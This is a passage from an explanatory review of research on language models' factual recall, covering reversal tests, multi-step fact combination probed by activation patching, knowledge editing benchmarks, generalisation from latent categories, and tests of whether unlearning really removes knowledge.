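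Accuracy depended mostly on the last few words before the answer. The first copy scored 0.0% on "- Capital of X:" but 94.8% on "- Capital of X is". Jang and colleagues traced this to the model's internal state just before the answer. Replacing the list form's state with the statement form's raised accuracy from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap cut accuracy on the statement form from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state taken from a question about a different country worked nearly as well, so the swap did not work simply by supplying the answer.

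The effect varies between models. With practice on statements only, Pythia-1.4B scored 4.0% on the list form and Llama 3.2 1B scored 4.8%, but Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3%. Qwen had probably already learned more about such requests in pretraining. Larger models trained to follow instructions may do better still, but Jang and colleagues did not test any.

### A forward question in the same form

Jang and colleagues' result reveals a problem with many reversal tests, although they did not test reversals themselves. A reversed question usually changes the form as well as the direction. Suppose the training text is "The capital of X is Y" and the test is "- Country whose capital is Y:". A model might fail because it has to go from Y to X, or because it can't retrieve these facts when the prompt is a list. Testing recall with the wording of the training text can't distinguish between the two explanations.

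The test therefore needs a forward question in the same form as the reversed one, here "- Capital of X:". These invented scores show how to read the results:

| Forward, trained form | Forward, list form | Reversed, list form | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% | the list form alone could explain the failure |
| 99% | 98% | 0% | the direction is the likely cause |
| 20% | 15% | 0% | the model has not learned the facts well enough |

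An in-context baseline can't replace this control, because it doesn't test retrieval from the weights, which is the step that the form disrupted.

The match can't be perfect, because a reversed question needs its own words for the relation. For example, "Abmes include …" ends differently from any forward question about gruds. So it helps to use the reversed wording on other facts the model learned in that order, such as "Mibs include femp" in the toy test.

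The original celebrity experiment already contained such a check, because Berglund and colleagues tested both one-way subsets with the same kind of description-to-name prompts. The description-first facts also gave the models practice at answering these prompts. In the capitals experiment, a little practice on some facts made others retrievable in the same form, but in the celebrity experiment it did not help at all with the name-first facts. The score of zero on those facts is therefore hard to attribute to the form of the question.

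### Facts that strong models store but do not produce

The gap between storing and retrieving a fact also appears in much stronger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* distinguishes facts a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts it stored but can't retrieve (lost keys). It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, giving them the original text cut off just before the second of the fact's two entities. A model counted as storing the fact if it could usually complete the sentence, or answer a direct question put at that point. To count as knowing the fact, it had to answer four questions without the text, two direct and two reversed.

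By this measure, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when answering without thinking, and 11% or 12% with thinking. Small models stored fewer facts. The smallest Gemma 3, with a billion weights, failed to store 85% of them.

Without thinking, GPT-5 scored 9 points lower on reversed questions than on direct ones. Thinking raised its score by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap to 2 points. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not otherwise recall, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. This supports the idea that thinking mostly helps models recall facts they have already stored.

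For reversed questions, though, "lost keys" may be the wrong description. The storage test follows the order of the original text, so it shows only that a model can get from the first entity to the second. If the two directions have separate entries, as Coda-Forno and colleagues infer, a model can have the forward entry without the reversed one. It could still reach the answer through thinking, by proposing names and checking them. A better test would also check whether the model can complete passages that mention the entities in the opposite order.

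Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Both wordings were ordinary questions, a form on which these models have been trained extensively, so this result need not conflict with the results on capitals.

### How thinking and practice help recall

A question such as who wrote a certain book has no intermediate steps, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help a model answer it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared two Gemini models and a Qwen model with thinking switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted how often at least one was right. Thinking raised this figure in every model, and nearly doubled Qwen's on one set of questions. With thinking, the models therefore reached correct answers that they hardly ever gave without it.

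Part of the benefit of thinking came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The filler stopped helping when it was very long, and it never did as well as real thinking.

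The rest came from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name if it answered immediately, but the right one after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the improvement.

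False facts in the thinking had the opposite effect. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every checkable fact in the thinking was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. A model that reverses a fact by proposing names and checking them could likewise reach a wrong answer if it recalls a false fact along the way.

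Models can also improve without reasoning before they answer. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning on factual questions that the model had to answer immediately, then tested it on different facts. Accuracy rose by a relative 27% or so across three model families. On one set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B went from 30.2% to 46.4%. The original models could usually produce the newly correct answers within 256 attempts. Training had mostly moved these answers from the bottom of the model's list of likely responses to the top.

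Reinforcement learning with thinking switched on has a similar effect. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, answered 45.2% of trivia questions correctly without thinking and 60.1% with it. Training on other trivia questions raised its accuracy with thinking to 70.0%. The model's written reasoning did not look much better after training, and the model often just reached the right answer sooner.

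All these gains require the correct answer to already have some small probability, which thinking or practice can then raise. Real facts often meet this condition in both directions, because pretraining texts state many of them both ways. Invented facts learned in one order may meet it only in that order. When the order was reversed, Berglund and colleagues found that the correct name was no more probable than a wrong one, and the fine-tuned model of Chaudhry and colleagues did not produce it in 16 attempts. Those facts do not seem to be stored in the reverse direction.

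## Mid to late 2026: Facts that models can recite but not combine

A model may fail a reversal because it never stored the fact in the direction of the question. Models also fail two-step questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", which use both facts in the direction the model learned them, so these failures need another explanation. Karmim and colleagues tested models on people who appeared in no text that combined facts. Even when a model correctly answered a separate question about each fact, it nearly always failed to join the two.

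Much larger models have a milder version of the problem. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions from memory with thinking switched off, although they could recite every fact involved. When the prompt contained the facts, with invented names and mixed in with 16 decoy chains, they scored at least 94% on chains of up to three steps.

Two papers from the second half of 2026 looked for the cause by changing models' internal states while they answered.

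### Copying an internal state

After each layer of a transformer, every token has an internal state that the next layer works on. Activation patching replaces one of these states with another and checks whether the answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) concentrates on the version in which the new state comes from an earlier run on a different input. Jang and colleagues used this method to swap states between two ways of asking for a capital.

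*PatchLens* (2026), which explains such methods to non-experts, gives an example with three runs:

1. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its internal states.
2. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".
3. The model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but at one token and one layer the researcher inserts the saved state from the first run.

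If the third answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied state contained enough information to change the answer. If it remains "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else, and the researcher tries another layer or token. A linear probe can show that a state contains information, but patching can also show that the information affects the answer.

### Biomedical facts, learned and not joined

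In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (July 2026), Dai, Rao and colleagues used real facts from a biomedical database and an academic one. The facts were so obscure that, before fine-tuning, the models correctly answered at most 6% of questions about them. In one example, the model learns that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It is then tested on the held-out question of which drug targets the genes or proteins that embryos express.

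They fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on 1,000 facts at a time. The models recalled 97% to nearly 100% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the two-step questions correctly. The last column of the table shows how the largest model in each family scored after patching.

| Model and facts | Recall | Two-step questions | After patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, biomedical | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% |
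| Qwen2.5-7B, academic | 98.2% | 6.8% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic | 97.5% | 7.2% | 22.2% |

Neither larger models nor fewer facts solved the problem. Two-step accuracy stayed between 8% and 18% in every biomedical run with 100 to 10,000 facts.

Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned separate models on only the facts behind a single question. These models reached about 30% in most conditions, and two Qwen models reached about 60% when training updated all their weights. Successful models usually needed several more passes over the data after they had memorised the facts. But the higher scores may not come from combining facts, because a model that has just learned one protein and one drug can answer a question about a drug by repeating the only drug it was taught.

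Their questions about what two things have in common, such as which protein carries both Acitretin and Propiolactone, have a similar weakness. The training facts give the answer, ALB, for each drug separately, so a model can answer correctly by recalling just one of the two facts. The models scored 77% to 98% on these questions without patching.

### Moving a state to another layer

Dai and colleagues used a method they call self-patching, which copies states from one layer to another within a single question, whereas ordinary patching needs a second prompt. For the question about embryos, they replaced the model's state for "embryo" after one layer with its state for the same word after a different layer, then let the model continue from there. They tried every pair of layers.

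Copying a state from one layer to another adds no new information to the model. If the right answer then appears, the model already had a state that could lead to it, but in a layer where it didn't. The most useful copies moved states from early or late layers into middle ones. Dai and colleagues infer that fine-tuning stores facts where the model can recite them, while the model combines facts in its middle layers.

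Dai and colleagues repeated the search throughout training to see how the useful states spread. Some pairs of layers began to produce the right two-step answer around the time a model memorised the facts, and more did so as training continued. In successful runs, the model eventually answered correctly without any copying. In the others, the spread stopped before the model reached that point. The researchers think this is because training barely changes a model that already recites its training answers perfectly.

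Extra computation could also explain why the late-to-middle copies work, since putting a late state into a middle layer sends it through some of the layers a second time. Earlier studies reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found that models often retrieve the bridge correctly but don't use it in later layers, and a second pass could give them another chance to use it. This doesn't explain why early-to-middle copies also work, since those skip layers instead of repeating them.

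### The search used the answers

The patched scores in the table count a question as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so each question had 784 chances, and only someone who already knew the answer could tell which pairs had succeeded. The model therefore couldn't reach 50.4% accuracy in practice, and Dai and colleagues call the figure an "oracle upper bound".

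Such a large search also leaves room for luck. Suppose each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident. The chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.999^{784} \approx 54\%$$

This exaggerates the problem, because neighbouring layers have similar states and their copies tend to succeed or fail together. To measure the general effect of disturbing the model, Dai and colleagues also inserted states from unrelated questions. This raised Qwen2.5-7B from 12.4% to 19.4%. But they put each unrelated state into the same layer it came from, so the control had 28 chances per question instead of 784. Choosing one pair of layers on half of the questions and testing it on the other half would have avoided the problem.

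Other results suggest luck is not the main explanation. In about 500 runs where a model had memorised the facts but never answered the two-step question, patching the subject of the question recovered 64% of the answers, while patching a random token recovered 14%. States taken from the single-fact question also recovered answers, largely in the same pairs of layers.

The best evidence comes from a method that doesn't use the answers to the two-step questions during training. While a model learns the single facts, the method pulls the model's middle-layer state for the subject towards its late-layer state. Dai and colleagues picked the pair of layers in a pilot on Qwen2.5-3B and used the same relative depths in three other models. Two-step accuracy rose in all four models, for example from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% in Llama 3.2 3B. The models still recalled nearly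 all the facts.

A state's location therefore seems to matter, but how much is uncertain. In Qwen2.5-3B, the search with the answer key added 43 percentage points and the training method added 9. Some of the difference may be usable knowledge that the training method fails to reach, and some may be an artefact of the search.

### What should change when a fact changes

Researchers who edit models had already seen the same failure. Knowledge editing changes a chosen fact in a trained model, either by fine-tuning or by altering specific weights directly. If an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan, the model should also change its answer when asked to name the head of state of that person's country.

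Two benchmarks from 2023 test for such consequences. *MQuAKE* (2023) asks questions that depend on one or more edited facts. According to *PokeMQA* (2023), these questions take two to four steps and cover both made-up and real changes. When *MQuAKE* tested real changes on the model GPT-J, every editing method except fine-tuning gave almost perfect recall of the new facts, but accuracy on the multi-step questions was far below that of the unedited model. Having the model write out its reasoning helped a great deal, while making many edits at once lowered accuracy further.

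RippleEdits, the benchmark in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), checks whether related facts change along with the edited one. The editing methods tested on it often left the related facts unchanged.

A model can give the correct final answer on such a benchmark without using the right facts. For models that write out their steps, *PokeMQA* therefore adds a stricter score that counts a question as correct only if the final answer and every intermediate answer are correct.

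### When the new fact is the bridge

In November, Zhiyun Shi pointed out in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that these benchmarks mix two different kinds of question. If the edited fact comes last in the chain, the answer is the new word the model was just trained to produce. If the edited fact comes first, the new word is only an intermediate step, and the answer is something the model had already learned about it.

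An average score can hide this difference. In 241 of the 300 two-step MQuAKE cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5-7B, the answer is the new word, and ordinary fine-tuning gets 81% to 89% of such cases right across the three models tested. It gets only about 30% right on 213 questions where the new word is the bridge. The gap is similar on RippleEdits, where the scores are 26% to 30% on bridge questions and 76% to 80% on questions whose answer is the new word, though there are at most 40 questions of the latter kind per model.

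Shi gives examples of the failures. After learning that gelato comes from Portugal, a fine-tuned model still used the old bridge, Italy, and named Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin. After learning that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, it stopped at the new bridge and gave "Latvia" as the official language of her country.

This also bears on the earlier idea that a new fact should work better as the first step than as the second, because training stores it only in the lower layers. Results from AlphaEdit, a method that writes facts into the early layers, agree with this prediction. It got 30% to 58% of questions right when only the first fact was new, and 6% to 12% when only the second was. Ordinary fine-tuning appears to show the opposite, but the comparison is less clean because its success with new facts in second place may come from repeating the newly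 trained word. Naming the bridge accounts for 25% to 56% of the errors on bridge questions.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) also separates the two positions, with 240 questions for the first and 359 for the second. It scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the two-step answer separately, to distinguish a failure to combine facts from a failed edit.

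### Where the second step uses the bridge

To find where models use the bridge, Shi inserted the correct one while the model processed two-step questions. Shi replaced the model's state for a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" a certain person with its state for the country's name, taken from a neutral sentence like "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5-7B, inserting this state into layers 2 to 10 raised accuracy from 6% to 20%, compared with 34% when the question named the country. Inserting the state in late layers did little, presumably because too few layers remained to look up the second fact.

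Shi then ran ordinary two-step questions and blocked later tokens from attending to the bridge, starting at different layers. When the block started at layer 24 of 28, the model kept 99% of its correct answers, so the necessary information had already moved from the bridge to later tokens. The "middle layers" of this account therefore cover most of the network.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the state for the bridge phrase in those layers. At layer 24, this state resembled the new entity more than the old one in 23% of cases before any editing and in only 38% after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuned models recalled the new facts almost perfectly.

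On fill-in versions of the 213 questions, replacing the state with the one for the new entity raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% in fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and the other trained versions of it. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This is good evidence that the models could still carry out the second step. But the inserted state came from a sentence that names the new entity, so the experiment supplied the result of the first step. Self-patching uses only states that the model produced from the question itself, so it is better evidence that the model had the missing information.

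### Two ways to train the bridge

Both papers turned their diagnosis into an extra term in the training objective. The terms use the same measure of distance between a state h and a target g:

$$D(h, g) = \frac{\lVert h - g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

It is 0 when the state h matches the target g. Dai and colleagues take h from the subject in a middle layer and g from the same subject in a late layer. Shi takes h from a phrase that describes the bridge, such as "Yulia Lipnitskaya's country of citizenship", and g from the original model's state for "Latvia" in the neutral sentence, at the same layer. A further term keeps the states for other people's countries unchanged, so that the edit doesn't make the model treat those countries as Latvia too.

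These are the scores on the 213 bridge questions:

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| original facts, before editing | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| training term of Dai and colleagues | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| Shi's training term | 71% | 62% | 63% |

With Shi's term, the models combined a newly learned fact with an old one more often than they had combined two old facts. No two-step question appeared in training. The phrases used for the bridge matched part of about a quarter of the test questions, but the models scored about as high on the rest. The answers to 31 questions happened to appear in the ordinary training text, and leaving out those questions lowered the scores to between 57% and 66%.

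The marking was generous, because an answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in a short response to either of two versions of the question. Under a stricter rule that also rejects responses naming the bridge or the old answer, Shi's method scored 45% to 53%, the original facts 30% to 37%, and ordinary fine-tuning 11% to 21%.

Shi tested whether the target matters by replacing it and keeping everything else the same. Pulling the bridge towards the numbers the model uses to output the new word gave 22% or 23%. Pulling it towards an unrelated entity gave 15% to 23%. Neither the extra training pressure nor making the state produce the right word is therefore enough by itself.

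Dai and colleagues and Shi agree that a model can learn to reproduce a fact without having it in a form that the second step can use. Dai and colleagues think a usable state exists but is in the wrong layer, while Shi thinks ordinary fine-tuning never makes the bridge phrase resemble the new entity where the second step needs it. For edited facts, the poor scores for moving late states forward favour Shi's account.

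But the experiments differ too much to settle the question for new facts. Shi overwrote one familiar fact at a time, so the old answer still competed with the new one. Dai and colleagues taught 1,000 facts the models had not known. Testing Shi's term on the biomedical facts would be a fairer comparison.

Shi's method also requires the model to already know the bridge. On Balesni and colleagues' benchmark, which links fictional people to real things, the method raised Llama-3-8B's score from 17% to 49%. The model could answer 67% of the second steps when they were asked on their own. In the example of Russ and his invented spouse Hay, the original model would have no useful state for "Hay" to use as the target, so the method hasn't solved the case in which both facts are invented.

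### Facts that help a model learn other facts

A fact can also help a model answer a question without entailing the answer. Mehri and Schütze call a fact "active" if it helps a model generalise to something new, and "inert" if the model can recall it but it doesn't help. In October, they tested what makes a fact active or inert.

The researchers took a relation the model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, like "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on statements about emblems in a fictional novel, for example that Italy's emblem shows a crab. The statements never mentioned continents or the rule linking them to the labels. The experiment tested whether the model, after learning the emblems of some places, would also give Munich a crab.

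Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but some relations carried over to new subjects far better than others. Mehri and Schütze could predict which ones from the model before fine-tuning. They trained a linear probe to read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's internal state for a place, then compared the probe's accuracy on unseen places with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

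Across 70 relations, this accuracy correlated with later generalisation at r = 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models, so it accounts for about 76% to 85% of the variation in generalisation between relations (r²). The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for four other factors, including how well the model recalled the relation and how often its subjects appear in pretraining text.

Part of this is unsurprising, because the probe and the fine-tuned model have nearly the same task. Both see some European places with a common label and have to extend the label to others. The comparison with recall is more informative. The model's recall of a relation correlated with generalisation at only 0.63 to 0.74, and at 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the probe's accuracy. The models' mistakes also matched the probe's top guesses more often than they matched the answers the original model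 rated highest.

These results show that two facts a model recites equally well can differ greatly in how much they help it learn. They don't establish that linear structure causes generalisation, because nobody changed a relation's structure while holding everything else fixed.

"Crab" is the right answer for Munich only because the researchers generated the emblems by a rule. "Italy has a crab" and "Paris has a crab" do not entail that Munich has one, since the novelist could have given it a snail. A model that refused to guess would therefore fail this test without making a logical error.

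### Categories that nobody named

The same is true of *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova et al., 2026), a study of invented categories from the same month. It builds on the finding that people who are told robins have sesamoid bones readily conclude that sparrows have them too, but are less sure about whales. To test whether language models learn to do this, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues arranged eight nonsense creatures in a tree with three levels of branching. Creatures on the same branch shared properties, and closer relatives shared more.

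The training texts contained only sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly", in thirty wordings. They never named a category, unlike the taxonomy of Lampinen and colleagues. The researchers mixed the sentences into the ordinary pretraining text of partly trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models.

One creature also had an extra property P, which the texts never mentioned for its closest relative E. Each of the six more distant creatures had an extra property of its own, C₁ to C₆. The score compares how probable the model finds these properties for E:

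$$\text{advantage} = \log P(P \mid E) - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \log P(C_i \mid E)$$

If a model gave P a probability of 2% and each of the others 0.5%, the advantage would be log 4, or about 1.39. If the model's probabilities didn't depend on the tree, the advantage would average about zero.

The models did favour the property of the close relative. This preference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from training, so it depended on the hidden categories. The researchers could also reconstruct the whole tree from the internal states of an OLMo 2 model with a billion weights. But the facts and the preference faded within a few hundred training steps once the training data no longer included the invented sentences.

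More ordinary pretraining strengthened the effect, while larger models showed less of it. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise each fact so quickly that grouping the creatures becomes less necessary. Their larger Pythia models did memorise faster, but each size kept the learning rate from its original training, so size was not the only difference. Larger models might also need more data before they form the groups.

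These conclusions are reasonable guesses, but the training facts don't entail them, because two creatures can share every known property and differ in the next one. By contrast, "gruds are abmes" and "all abmes are rony" together entail that gruds are rony. Sobotka and colleagues note that psychologists in the 1970s found that people make judgements of the first kind by similarity, not logical entailment.

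The distinction matters for the earlier taxonomy tests, because Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their fine-tuned model got some reversals right by generalising from similarity. That counts as a shortcut in their tests but as success in the test with hidden categories. A model could do well on the hidden categories and still be unable to apply a stated rule to a creature that breaks the pattern.

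### Checking whether a removed fact is gone

Questions that combine facts are useful for testing unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, for example because it is private or under copyright. Asking for the removed fact directly is the simplest test, but *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why it is not enough: a model that no longer gives Tom Cruise's nationality may still name the continent his country is in.

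They built multi-step questions from facts in MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books. For example, they combined the facts that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France and that France is in Europe to ask on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. If the model answers "Europe", it may still be using a fact that unlearning was supposed to remove.

Their benchmark covers six forms of reasoning, including chains, elimination of alternatives, and arguments from a false consequence back to a false premise. Some models answer certain forms better than others even before unlearning, so they measure the relative drop in accuracy:

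$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

A fall from 80% to 20% gives a forget quality of 75%. A negative value means the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with three of the six unlearning methods tested. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training to make the facts less probable. The task-vector method subtracts the weight changes that fine-tuning on the facts would produce. Attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the facts.

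| Form of question | Gradient ascent | Task vector | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 72.0% | 59.0% | 5.8% |
| chain | 82.8% | 63.5% | −16.3% |
| elimination | 33.3% | 34.9% | 71.0% |
| false consequence | 88.6% | 27.6% | −43.9% |

A test using only direct questions and chains would give the task-vector method a forget quality of about 60%, but the other two forms show that much more of the knowledge remains accessible. Across three models and six methods, chains revealed more remaining knowledge than direct questions in 10 of 18 cases and less in the other 8. This mixed result makes sense if models have trouble combining facts without writing, since a model may then fail a chain even though it still has both facts.

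A correct answer may also be a guess. "Louis Joseph" sounds French, so a model could answer "Europe" without any stored fact about his citizenship, just as it could connect Scarlett Johansson with the United States. An elimination question may rule out so many alternatives that the remaining one is easy to guess. Qian and colleagues checked that their questions had unique answers and broke down into the intended facts, but these checks don't exclude guessing.

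Invented facts would allow a better control. Qian and colleagues describe an older benchmark, TOFU, which uses 200 fictitious authors who can't have appeared in pretraining. A researcher could put the same indirect questions to a model that had never learned about these authors, and count as leakage only how much better a model scores after unlearning them. The test should also include reversals, because if a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, removing one may leave the other in place.
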